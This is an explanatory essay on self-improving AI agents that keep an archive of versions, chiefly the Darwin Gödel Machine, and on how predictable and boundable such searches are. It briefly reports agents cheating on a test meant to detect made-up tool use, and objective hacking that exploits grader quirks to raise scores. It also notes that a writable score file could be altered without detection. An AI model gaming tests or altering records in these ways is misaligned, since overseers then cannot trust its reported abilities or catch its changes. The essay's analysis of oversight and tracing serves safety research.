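# Archive-based open-ended search and the unpredictability of self-improving agents

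## Self-improving agents, hill-climbing and archives

A self-improving agent is an AI agent that changes its own code or instructions, then uses the changed version to work and to make further changes. Some of these systems keep every working version in an archive and can start a new line of changes from any of them. Researchers in open-endedness, a field that studies processes that keep producing new things without a final goal, argue that this kind of search is harder to predict and to bound than one that always builds on the best version so far. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what one is trying to predict.

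An AI agent, in this sense, is a large language model together with a scaffold, the software that lets it act. The model alone takes in text and returns text. The scaffold includes the instructions, the memory, tools such as a command line or file editor, and the code that determines when to call the model and what to do with its output. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and Σ is the scaffold. An agent can improve itself by changing either one. When it changes only the scaffold, θ stays the same, and the next Σ depends on the earlier scaffolds and on what happened when the agent ran. A large pretrained model whose weights stay fixed is called a frozen foundation model.

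An agent can change a great deal while its underlying model stays frozen. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with a coding agent whose editing tool could only display or overwrite whole files. Later versions had a tool that could show selected lines and replace a single string. Changes like these, without any training of the model, raised the agent's success rate from 20.0% to 50.0% on the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software. Sakana AI, the Japanese company that helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, announced a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in June 2026.

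### From proofs to tests

The idea of self-improving machines is much older than language models. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" might follow once machines could design better machines. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules, but according to Ren and colleagues, it relied heavily on its user to discard the bad ones. Any self-modifying program needs a way to tell whether a change to itself is an improvement.

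*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program, called a Gödel machine, contains a formal description of itself. Its axioms cover the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. One part of the program deals with the environment. Another part, the proof searcher, generates candidate rewrites together with proofs until it proves that carrying out a rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then carries out that rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

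"Leaving the code as it is" includes continuing to search for something better. A proof that the rewrite beats this option therefore also shows that it beats waiting for an alternative, and Schmidhuber concludes that the accepted rewrites are globally optimal, with "no local maxima". The result holds relative to the axioms, the machine's resources and the proof search it started with. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Because of this limit, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, and a real machine must also ignore those it cannot prove useful within its time and memory.

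Almost no change to an agent that runs on a language model can be proved beneficial, since no known set of axioms describes how the model will respond to a new tool. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool that suits one setup and confuses the agent in another. Their Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with an experiment, in which it makes the change, runs the new version on a benchmark and checks the score. This made the scheme practical but gave up the proof's guarantee, which covers every future that the axioms allow. A score covers only the benchmark's tasks in that run, and the search can again get stuck at local maxima.

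### How a search gets stuck, and how an archive lets it return

Take an invented agent that solves 20 tasks out of 100, and suppose that the following versions are within its reach.

| Version | Made from | Change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (start) | none | 20 |
| B | A | makes a second attempt when the first one fails | 30 |
| C | A | swaps the whole-file editor for a line editor, with no instructions for its use | 16 |
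| D | C | adds instructions for the line editor | 34 |
| E | D | runs the project's tests after each edit | 45 |

Suppose also that no single change to B does better than 30.

Hill-climbing always continues from the best-scoring version found so far. If it tries C first, it drops C because 16 is lower than the current score of 20. It then tries B, which scores 30, and moves there. Every further change from B scores 30 or below, so the search never leaves B. Versions D and E score higher than B, but reaching them requires going through the lower-scoring C. C is a stepping stone, which is a version that has little value by the current score but later leads to a better one.

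A search with an archive keeps A, B and C. It may usually select B, but as long as C has some chance of selection, the search will eventually edit C again and can then reach D and later E. Something similar happened in the main SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues report that the agents created at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but their lineages later produced an agent better than all its predecessors.

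Latest-only search continues from the most recent working version, whatever its score. It can pass through C despite C's low score, but it cannot return to an earlier version. If the next edit to C produces a version that solves 9 tasks, the edit after that starts from that version.

The archive looks better in the table than it would to somebody in the middle of the search. After two changes the only visible scores are 20, 30 and 16, and nothing suggests that C is promising. A long run may collect dozens of versions like C, most of which lead to no improvement, and every attempt to build on one takes time and money. The final result can depend on which weak version the search happens to return to. Hill-climbing is also unpredictable in detail, because a language model proposes the edits and its output varies between calls, but an observer at least knows which version the next edit will start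 from.

### Novelty, quality diversity and open-endedness

The practice of keeping weaker versions comes from a research tradition that Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) describe for a general audience in *Open-endedness*. Novelty search drops the goal and favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. This comparison with earlier candidates distinguishes it from random search. In one simulation, it produced two-legged robots that walked better, on average, than robots selected for walking.

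Quality-diversity search compares scores only among candidates that behave in similar ways, and keeps the best example of each kind of behaviour. In one project, the quality-diversity algorithm MAP-Elites built a repertoire of walking gaits that a robot could then use to adapt quickly to damage.

Open-ended search is meant to go on producing new and interesting results without a final goal. Stanley and colleagues do not think that novelty search or quality diversity gets all the way there, since a robot has only so many interesting ways to walk and the search runs dry within days. A fully open-ended process, in their view, would have to produce new problems as well as new solutions. (A later formal definition refers to an observer who finds the results both novel and learnable.)

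By that standard, the self-improving agents of 2025 and 2026 are only partly open-ended. The Darwin Gödel Machine returns to weaker versions, but it scores all of them on a fixed benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues associate "true open-ended processes" with tasks that evolve along with the agents. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a successor that can also rewrite its procedure for proposing changes. They add that their results, which come from fixed sets of tasks and frozen models, do not establish unbounded improvement. An argument about open-ended search in general may therefore apply only partly to these agents.

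### Path, score and behaviour

Three things may be unpredictable about such a search: which modifications the system will make (path unpredictability), how high the benchmark score will go (score unpredictability), and how the resulting agent will act outside the benchmark (behaviour unpredictability).

Evolutionary biologists have long had to distinguish the path a population takes from the fitness it reaches. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that if the tape of life were replayed from the beginning, it would come out very differently, because small early differences grow. *Replaying the Tape of Life*, a study that tries to quantify this, notes that biologists had not settled on a precise definition of predictability for evolutionary paths. Experiments suggest that predictability depends on what one measures. According to *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict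 fitness*, populations that start from the same genotype and adapt to the same conditions often undergo different changes in their DNA, but their fitness rises in a highly reproducible way. Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, attribute this in part to diminishing returns: a mutation tends to help less in an organism that is already fitter. Less fit populations therefore tend to gain more from their next mutation, and the differences in fitness shrink.

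Self-improving agents could work the same way. One run might add the second attempt first and the line editor later, another might build a search tool instead, and both might finish with scores near 45. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and got a mean score of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. If the score came from 50 tasks, as in their main Polyglot experiment, the standard deviation is about one task. This is good evidence, as far as three runs go, that the score is repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the runs made the same changes in the same order.

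Other systems give less repeatable results. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two methods by which a web-browsing agent writes down lessons from past tasks and consults them later. They ran each setup three times. In 17 of 24 comparisons, the agent's scores varied more between runs with a memory than without one, which Ye and colleagues attribute to early accidents that enter the memory and affect everything that follows. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes an agent that tries to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems. Gains from ordinary engineering were similar in every run. On one benchmark, though, the gain depended on a non-obvious reformulation of the training objective, which the agent found in only two of four runs. It seems that an unpredictable search can still give repeatable scores when many different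 changes lead to improvement, but not when only one does.

Part of the variation in scores has nothing to do with the search. The same agent, tested twice, will usually score differently. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, split the variance of an observed score into two terms:

Var(observed score) = σ² + τ²

Here σ² is the variance in scores when one fixed version is tested repeatedly, and τ² is the variance in true quality between the versions that separate runs produce. In 1,030 runs of seven methods that improve agents with frozen models, σ was at most 4.5 percentage points and τ ranged from 0 to 12.3. Only τ measures score unpredictability in the sense used here. Testing the same version more times averages out the noise measured by σ but doesn't change τ.

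An agent's score can also rise without a matching improvement in what it can do. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains reported in earlier papers and found that adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions typically recovered about 90% of the gain. The sentence usually exploited a quirk of the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After they fixed the evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8. Objective hacking means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Someone who had predicted those scores exactly would still have misjudged what the agents could do.

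Bounding a system is different from predicting it. A bound is a limit on what the system can become or do that can be relied on before the search runs. For example, the roll of a die is unpredictable, but it will be between one and six. Similarly, the designer of a Gödel machine cannot predict which rewrite it will find, but if the axioms are true, no rewrite it accepts will lower its expected utility. By contrast, three Polyglot runs with similar scores support a forecast for the fourth run but set no limit on it.

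A bound on one aspect of an agent may leave other aspects unbounded. For example, no agent can score above 100% on a benchmark, but this does not limit how it behaves elsewhere. Freezing the model seems a more useful bound, but *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that this does not by itself fix the resources a system can draw on, because the environment may supply further information.

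### Foreseeing and tracing

It is often possible to trace how a result came about even when nobody could have predicted it before the run. *AgentGA* (2026), which describes a system that evolves code solutions, shows two chains of work that begin from the same point. The agent opens a different file and tries a different model first in each chain, and every later step builds on those choices, so the two can end up searching in quite different directions. A run of this system cannot be replayed from a random seed, but an auditor can use its stored files to go through what happened.

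If an archive records the parent of each version, one can trace the lineage of any agent, the chain of modifications that connects it to the first. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) does this with the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which give every agent's parent, proposed change and result on each task. Two of its findings would have been hard to guess in advance. Three different failures, in two code repositories, led to the same proposal, which was to let the editor change a range of lines. And a typical edit in the SWE-bench run repaired about 7 of the 58 tasks and broke about 6.

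Developers of these systems rely on tracing for safety. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a plain-language account of the project, Sakana AI describes an experiment in which some versions of the agent cheated on a test meant to detect made-up tool use. The company credits the recorded lineage with letting its researchers catch this quickly, though they did so after the cheating version had run. Tracing also depends on records that the agent cannot change undetected, and *AgentGA* reads its scores from a writable file that has no hash of its own to reveal changes.

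## How the Darwin Gödel Machine searches

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a single coding agent with only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing whole files. To make each new agent, it picks an agent from the archive, looks at one of that agent's failures for something to improve, has the agent make the change to its own code, and tests the result. Zhang and colleagues ran this procedure 80 times in their main experiments.

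In the code that Zhang and colleagues published, the search and the agent are separate programs, and agents can change only the agent program. The rule for choosing parents, the tests and the conditions for entering the archive stay as the designers wrote them.

### One iteration

In each iteration, the machine draws a parent from the archive at random, with weighted probabilities, and then picks something for that parent to work on. On Polyglot, it always picks a task the parent has failed, and according to He, each failed task is equally likely to be picked.

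On SWE-bench, the parent sometimes gets a goal that the designers wrote in advance, such as to stop submitting empty patches (ones that make no changes to the code). If at least 10% of the parent's attempts ended in empty patches, it has a 25% chance of getting this goal. Any parent that doesn't get it has a 25% chance of getting a goal about coping with randomness in the model's output. If the parent gets neither goal and has run into the model's length limit on a task it failed, it has a 25% chance of getting a goal about very long inputs. Otherwise, it works from a task it failed, which happens between 42% and 75% of the time, depending on which goals apply to it.

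A separate model then diagnoses the failure. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1, which they found better at reasoning than the other models available to them. The model receives the agent's code, the log of the failed attempt, the patch the agent submitted, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It lists possible improvements, chooses one, and writes it up as a GitHub issue, the kind of request programmers post when they want a change to shared software. The prompt rules out improvements that would help with only one issue or one repository. It also includes the designers' advice, such as keeping tools general and avoiding loops that might never end.

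All this narrows the search before the agent has edited anything. It may help explain why three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the editor change a range of lines. The first agent's editing tool also came with a note that it did not support line-range edits, which is close to a suggestion to add them.

The parent then implements the proposal as it would any coding task, except that the repository is its own. It works only from the write-up because, as He points out, it never receives the failed task. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agents during this step in both experiments. For testing, Zhang and colleagues kept the same model for SWE-bench but switched to OpenAI's o3-mini for Polyglot, so in the Polyglot run o3-mini used tools that Claude had written.

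The child must then run and show that it can still edit code. A child that has lost this ability can neither solve tasks nor modify itself, so the machine discards it. About half of the attempts in the main SWE-bench run failed this check. Every child that passes goes into the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so they tested in stages. The first ten tasks mainly check that the child can edit code. A child that passes attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140. On Polyglot, a child has to solve over 40% of the first ten tasks before it gets the next 50.

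As a result, some scores in the archive are much more precise than others. Suppose an agent would solve 40% of all possible tasks of a given kind. If the test tasks were a random sample of these, its score would have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points on ten tasks, 6 on 60 and 3.5 on 200. The machine uses all these scores in the same way when it chooses the next parent.

### The selection rule

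An agent's chance of becoming the next parent depends on its benchmark score and on how many working children it already has. Write the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let n be the number of working children. The rule computes two numbers for each agent:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 (score − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + n)

Each eligible agent has a weight, s × h, and its chance of selection is that weight divided by the sum of all eligible agents' weights. The factor s rises with the agent's score along an S-shaped curve and equals 0.5 when the score is 0.5. The factor h starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 after the agent's first working child, 1/3 after its second, and so on. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible, and they would have no failures to diagnose.

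Suppose that the machine has to choose among three agents.

| Agent | Score | Working children | s | h | s × h | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 24% |
| Q | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 65% |
| R | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 11% |

Hill-climbing would pick P every time, but this rule picks P only about one time in four. (A real archive would hold at least two more agents, because P has four working children. They would lower all three percentages without changing the ratios between them.)

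Before it had any children, P had the highest weight, 0.5. Its first working child cut this to 0.25, below Q's 0.269, but P would need ten working children before its weight fell below R's. Under this rule, a close rival's weight exceeds the leader's after the leader has had only a few working children, while a weak agent's does so only after many more.

The count of children is a rough guide to how thoroughly the machine has explored an agent. It includes only working children, so a parent whose children all fail keeps its full weight however often the machine has tried it. The count also doesn't reflect how well the children perform, so an agent with four excellent children has the same h as an agent with four poor ones.

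The rule can also be applied to the invented search with versions A, B and C, in which the weak version C led to something better. After two changes, A scores 0.20 and has two children, B scores 0.30, and C scores 0.16. The rule gives B a 71% chance of being the next parent, C 19% and A 9%. If the machine picks B and produces another working agent that scores 0.30, C's chance falls to 14% because the new agent also competes for selection.

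Zhang and colleagues point out that every agent keeps some chance of selection, so any path to improvement stays feasible "given sufficient compute". But a run of 80 iterations may well end before the machine returns to a particular stepping stone, so whether a run of fixed length gets past B depends partly on luck.

Luck in testing can also determine whether an agent gains a line of descendants. If an agent has tried only ten tasks, solving four instead of three raises its score from 0.30 to 0.40 and its s from 0.119 to 0.269, which more than doubles its weight. Hill-climbing is also vulnerable to luck, since an overrated agent can take the lead and keep it until another agent beats its inflated score. Under the archive rule, the overrated agent at least loses weight with each working child.

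The midpoint of 0.5 suits agents that score near 0.5, but the curve flattens at much higher scores. Agents with scores of 0.80 and 0.90 have almost the same s, 0.953 and 0.982, so the choice between them would depend almost entirely on how many children each has. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed midpoint with the average of the three best scores so far. If that average is 0.85, the two agents have s values of 0.378 and 0.622, so the difference in score again affects the choice. They left the other factor, h, unchanged.

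### Counting the possible histories

One way to see what the archive adds is to count family trees, that is, the possible records of which agent descends from which. Suppose that every child works and that the machine makes one child per iteration. In the first iteration, only the initial agent can be the parent. In the second there are two possible parents, in the third there are three, and so on. The number of possible trees after T iterations is therefore

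1 × 2 × 3 × … × T = T!

Latest-only search always produces the same tree, a single unbranched chain. The number of trees hill-climbing can produce falls between those of latest-only and archive-based search. After each new child, the best agent is either that child or the previous best, so the next iteration has two possible parents. The first iteration has only one, so T iterations can produce 2^(T−1) trees.

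| Iterations | Archive | Hill-climbing | Latest-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 1 |
| 80 | about 7 × 10^118 | about 6 × 10^23 | 1 |

Anyone who knows the scores can predict a hill-climber's next parent, unless two agents tie for the lead. The archive rule selects parents probabilistically, so even someone who has also read all the code can only give each agent's probability of being chosen.

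Actual runs have fewer possible trees than the table shows. About half of the SWE-bench attempts produced no working agent, and 40 working children allow 40! possible trees, or about 8 × 10^47. The machine also picks parents in batches, two at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot, so agents made in the same batch cannot descend from one another.

Even the corrected count greatly overstates how hard the search is to predict, because it treats all parents as if they were equally likely. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, accounts for their unequal probabilities. In the example with P, Q and R, the choice is about as uncertain as an even draw among 2.4 agents. The correction is modest for a single draw, but it applies again at every iteration, and it would be larger in an archive with one strong childless agent and many weak ones.

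A more serious problem is that different trees can produce much the same agent. Two lineages may contain the same changes in a different order, or arrive independently at the same tool, which is likely if the diagnosis keeps producing the same proposal. The number of trees therefore measures, at best, how unpredictable the path is, and it leaves out what the modifications were. It does not estimate how much the final scores or the agents' behaviour will vary.

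The count also leaves out randomness that comes from the language model rather than the archive. A language model generates text piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece, and the program draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the program almost always takes the most likely piece, while at 1.0 it draws according to the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used 1.0 for every model in every experiment, so the same parent, given the same proposal twice, will usually write two different changes.

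So latest-only search has one family tree but a vast number of possible histories. Suppose, for illustration, that each modification could come out in 100 ways that matter. Ten iterations of latest-only search could then go 100^10, or 10^20, different ways. The archive would multiply this by 10!, or about 3.6 million, which is a large factor but far smaller than the 10^20 possibilities that exist without it. The random choice of a failed task adds more possibilities, and adds the same number with or without an archive.

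An archive may make the final agent easier to predict in one respect, because fewer modifications usually separate it from the first agent. If all 80 children worked and every agent in the archive had the same chance of selection, the last agent would be, on average, about five modifications away from the first. Under latest-only search, it would be 80 modifications away. The machine's actual rule favours agents without children, which probably makes its lineages longer than five steps, but they will still usually be much shorter than the latest-only chain. However, anyone trying to predict the last agent would have more branches to consider.

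### Four rules for choosing the next parent

The Darwin Gödel Machine's search rule is easy to confuse with hill-climbing (greedily choosing the best agent), latest-only search, and novelty search.

| Rule | Next parent | Use of the benchmark score in choosing it | Possible family trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive rule of the Darwin Gödel Machine | a random draw with weights s × h | a higher score improves the odds | T! |
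| Greedy choice | the best agent so far | the score alone decides | 2^(T−1) |
| Latest-only search | the newest working agent | none | 1 |
| Novelty search | an agent whose behaviour differs from what came before | none | up to T! |

A search can store its old agents without branching. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a system that keeps all its earlier agents and their results but follows a greedy rule of always continuing from the best agent. That agent looks through the stored results for ideas, using a tool that summarises them. An earlier agent becomes a parent again only if it is still the best.

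What counts as "best" in this system is not just the benchmark score. Robeyns and colleagues rank agents by a utility that gives half its weight to the score, a quarter to low cost and a quarter to speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Cost and time are measured per problem, with costs above $10 counted as $10 and times above 300 seconds counted as 300 seconds. If the agent runs out of time, the system halves its utility, U. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its problems at $2 and 120 seconds each has a utility of 0.60. An agent that solves 60% but needs $6 and 240 seconds per problem has a utility of only 0.45. The system would continue from the first agent, but another greedy search would choose the second if it ranked agents only by the share of problems they solve.

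To reproduce this approach, Zhang and colleagues tested a greedy version of their machine that always continues from the best performer. That version is the natural comparison for judging whether an archive makes search less predictable than hill-climbing.

The better-known comparison uses latest-only search. In Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode, each new working agent replaces the stored one, so this version has to build on harmful changes that a hill-climber would reject. They call it the machine "without open-ended exploration", though that name suggests a version that simply pursues the highest score.

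The latest-only version, which has no archive, loses both the ability to return to earlier agents and any preference for good ones. It scored far below the full machine, but this gap does not show how much of the archive's benefit came from stepping stones and how much from being able to abandon bad changes. A hill-climber can also abandon bad changes, but it never branches from a weaker agent.

In latest-only search, the benchmark score plays no part in choosing the parent. Benchmark failures still help shape the next change, because the machine continues to show o1 a task that the agent failed.

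Zhang and colleagues took inspiration for their selection rule from Go-Explore, an earlier algorithm for problems in which useful discoveries are rare. They call the factor h a "novelty bonus", but it depends only on how many working children an agent has. An exact copy of an existing agent would enter the archive with no children and receive the full bonus of 1. An agent that worked in a completely new way would have a bonus of only 0.2 once it had four working children.

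The algorithm archives every child that can still edit code, so admission does not depend on novelty either. Zhang and colleagues write of keeping a new agent "if it is interestingly new" when they describe the ideas behind the machine, but the algorithm does not test for this. Any variety in the archive comes from the models' proposals, random sampling and returning to neglected agents.

When the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses a parent, it reduces each agent's results on the fixed benchmark to one number, s. Two agents that each solve 30% of the tasks get the same s, even if they have no solved task in common. Novelty search would need a description of what each agent does and a way to measure the distance between descriptions. For a coding agent, the description could list which tasks it solves, or which tools it uses and in what order. The search would then favour agents whose descriptions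 differ from earlier ones.

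## Theoretical reasons to expect unpredictable results

The case for expecting surprises from these searches starts with a problem that affects any search guided by a score. Lehman and Stanley (2011) point out in *Abandoning Objectives* that a score favors candidates that seem close to the goal, but the path to the goal may run through candidates that seem further away. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To get free, they first have to push their fingers together, which looks like the wrong direction. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score will not reach the goal in a reasonable time.

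Some researchers train systems on a series of graded tasks so that they can reward each stepping stone in turn, which requires knowing them beforehand. Lehman and Stanley argue that stepping stones become harder to identify in advance as the goal becomes more ambitious, and that identifying them may be impossible. Novelty search avoids this problem by rewarding any behavior that is new. For example, it rewards a simulated two-legged robot for falling over in a new way. Once the search has run out of new ways to fall, only a robot that stays upright for a while counts as new, so the search can arrive at walking without a reward for walking itself.

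Researchers disagree about how common deception is. Lehman and Stanley cite some who think others exaggerate its importance, and one who concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging. The Darwin Gödel Machine seems to have met both deceptive and non-deceptive problems. Line-range editing was an obvious improvement, but the low scores of the agents from iterations 4 and 56 did not indicate what would descend from them.

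Predicting which modifications a successful run will make requires knowing the stepping stones in advance, whether the search is a hill-climber or keeps an archive. But in the invented search with versions A to E, a hill-climber could build only on A and B, while a search with an archive could build on all five. The archive therefore enlarges the set of agents the search can produce, which is a reason to think the search's results are harder to bound. This reason is fairly weak, because relying on the hill-climber's smaller set requires knowing where the hill-climber will get stuck, and finding that out usually means trying the edits.

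### Unplanned and unbounded

Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, apply the same thinking to human achievement. They describe painting a masterpiece as discovering it within the set of all possible images. Nobody can plan the route to a particular masterpiece, even though we can describe the set exactly. For example, a digital picture with a million pixels and 256 possible shades of grey per pixel must be one of 256^1,000,000 possible pictures.

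That bound is useless because the set contains nearly every outcome anyone might hope for or fear. Other processes that cannot be planned have more informative bounds. In chess, a bishop that starts on a light square never reaches a dark one, however the game goes, because every legal bishop move keeps it on the same colour. To establish such a bound, one must find a property that every possible step preserves, which does not require knowing which steps will occur.

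Lehman and Stanley themselves answer the objection that novelty search might wander for ever through new behaviours by arguing that the task limits the behaviours available. A walking robot can move only as physics and its body allow, and if its behaviour is described by where it ends up, a huge number of different controllers count as the same behaviour. They also expect behaviours to appear roughly in order from simple to complex, because their algorithm starts with small neural networks and gradually adds to them. Without such limits, novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains", according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012).

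A coding agent has no body to limit it, and its code can grow as complex as the computer's memory allows. Any comparable limit has to come from something the agent cannot edit, such as the permissions of the machine it runs on.

The stepping-stone argument is a stronger objection to limits that rely on milestones, such as a plan to stop a run when its agents come close to some worrying ability. If stepping stones rarely resemble what they lead to, an agent may be one edit away from that ability without looking close to it, just as version C was one edit away from more than doubling its score.

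### A definition that includes surprise

Lehman and Stanley treat unpredictability as typical of open-ended search. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make it part of the definition of open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They imagine a system that produces a sequence of results, called artifacts, and an observer who tries to predict them. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later artifact T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions.

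Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if an observer stops learning at any point, some later artifact will always be even harder for them to predict. Learnability means that the observer predicts any given artifact better after seeing more of the artifacts before it.

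Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why an open-ended system needs both novelty and learnability. If the screen shows static, the observer soon learns its statistics, and after that no future picture is harder to predict than any other, so the system lacks novelty. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the pictures may be novel, but the earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one. By this standard, random variation in a language model's output would not make an agent open-ended.

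How much predictability the definition leaves is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the average loss is 1 − t/T.

| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 10 | Loss on artifact 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 9 | – | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 99 | – | – | 0.01 |

The loss rises along each row, as novelty requires, and falls down each column, as learnability requires. An observer who has seen only the first artifact would predict artifact 100 very badly. But an observer who keeps watching gets steadily better at predicting the next artifact, with a loss of 0.20 on artifact 5, 0.10 on artifact 10 and 0.01 on artifact 100. The loss also always stays below 1. A loss of T − t would meet both conditions too, but the next artifact would then always be equally hard to predict, and the loss on distant artifacts would have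 no upper limit. A system can therefore be open-ended in this sense whether or not its next step is hard to predict, and whether or not the observer's loss is bounded.

A system that changes in small steps may be easier to predict for an observer who knows its recent versions. POET, an earlier system that Hughes and colleagues count as open-ended, evolves simulated terrains together with agents that learn to cross them. They consider its terrains learnable because each mutation is small, so a terrain's ancestors are a good guide to its features. Similarly, a coding agent that makes a small edit to itself passes most of its code to its child, so someone who has read the parent's code already knows much of the child's. But even a small edit can have a large effect on behaviour.

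Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, an oracle that knows perfect play in Go would find nothing new in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. An average human player would find AlphaZero's moves novel but would at some point be unable to learn from them, and the program would then stop being open-ended for that player. It also matters how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, begins to run out of novelty after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended.

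The loss ℓ determines which features of an artifact count, and the observer has to fix it before knowing anything about the system. The same self-improving agent may therefore be open-ended under one loss and not under another. A run whose benchmark scores level off has stopped being novel if ℓ measures errors in predicting those scores, but it may still be novel if ℓ measures errors in predicting the agents' code, because the agents may keep finding different ways to reach the same score.

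This definition cannot be used to show that archives make agents unpredictable, because calling an agent open-ended in this sense already assumes that its later versions are hard to foresee from earlier ones. To test that assumption, researchers would have to record predictions and measure how wrong they were. Hughes and colleagues also do not require an archive. Their leading example is AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which improved by playing against itself to win. They add that a system can satisfy both conditions and still leave much of a problem unexplored. Other researchers found strategies that beat programs modelled on AlphaZero and that even amateurs could learn. A long series of surprises is therefore poor evidence that observers have seen everything a system might do.

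### Questions that no program can always answer

Some limits on prediction hold for every observer who works by computation. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

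The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it ever outputs the word "delete". To find out whether a program P stops, one could write a new program that runs P silently and then outputs "delete". The new program outputs the word only if P stops, so the checker would solve Turing's problem. Since no program can solve it, no such checker can exist. The same construction works for other properties.

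A self-improving agent that edits code in a general-purpose language such as Python can, in principle, write any program, so Rice's theorem applies to it. The theorem applies equally to a hill-climber that edits Python and to a human programmer. It concerns the programs a search might produce, whereas an archive affects which of them the search edits next. The theorem supports the view that self-modifying code is hard to predict, but it gives no reason to think that archives make it harder.

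Rice's theorem still allows many bounds on what programs do. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs, and a checker may return "don't know". A search that rejects every version its checker cannot verify, as the Gödel machine does, has a reliable bound, but it also throws away useful versions. Time limits help too, because running a program for ten minutes shows what it does in its first ten minutes, given the same input and the same random choices. However, this reveals the behavior only after the program has run, and only for the inputs tested.

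Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, connect computability with open-endedness more directly. They study deterministic systems whose rules and starting state an observer knows completely, so missing information cannot explain any difficulty in prediction. They begin with a weak definition, under which a system is open-ended if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. One common measure of a state's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. By that measure, a program that lists all strings of 0s and 1s in order is open-ended, even though its next string is always easy to predict.

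They therefore define strong open-ended evolution, in which complexity must also avoid large drops. If C(n) is the complexity of the state at time n, then for all i ≤ j:

C(i) ≤ C(j) + γ(j)

Here γ(j) is the permitted drop, which must grow more slowly than the complexity itself. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use three measures of complexity that give low values to random strings, so a system cannot count as open-ended by producing noise. They prove that complexity by these measures cannot keep growing stably in a decidable system, one where an algorithm can answer the relevant questions about future states. Any system with strong open-ended evolution must therefore be undecidable, so knowing all its rules would not be enough to predict it in general.

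This is the strongest theoretical link between open-endedness and unpredictability, but it is hard to apply to actual agents. Applying it requires showing that an agent's complexity keeps growing without large drops. An archive that deletes nothing might help prevent the drops, because earlier versions remain available, but it does not make complexity grow. The proof also assumes infinitely many possible states, while real computers have finite memory and real runs end. An algorithm can always determine the outcome of a finite run, if only by repeating the run with the same random choices. The practical obstacle is the time and computing power this takes, which has nothing to do with undecidability.

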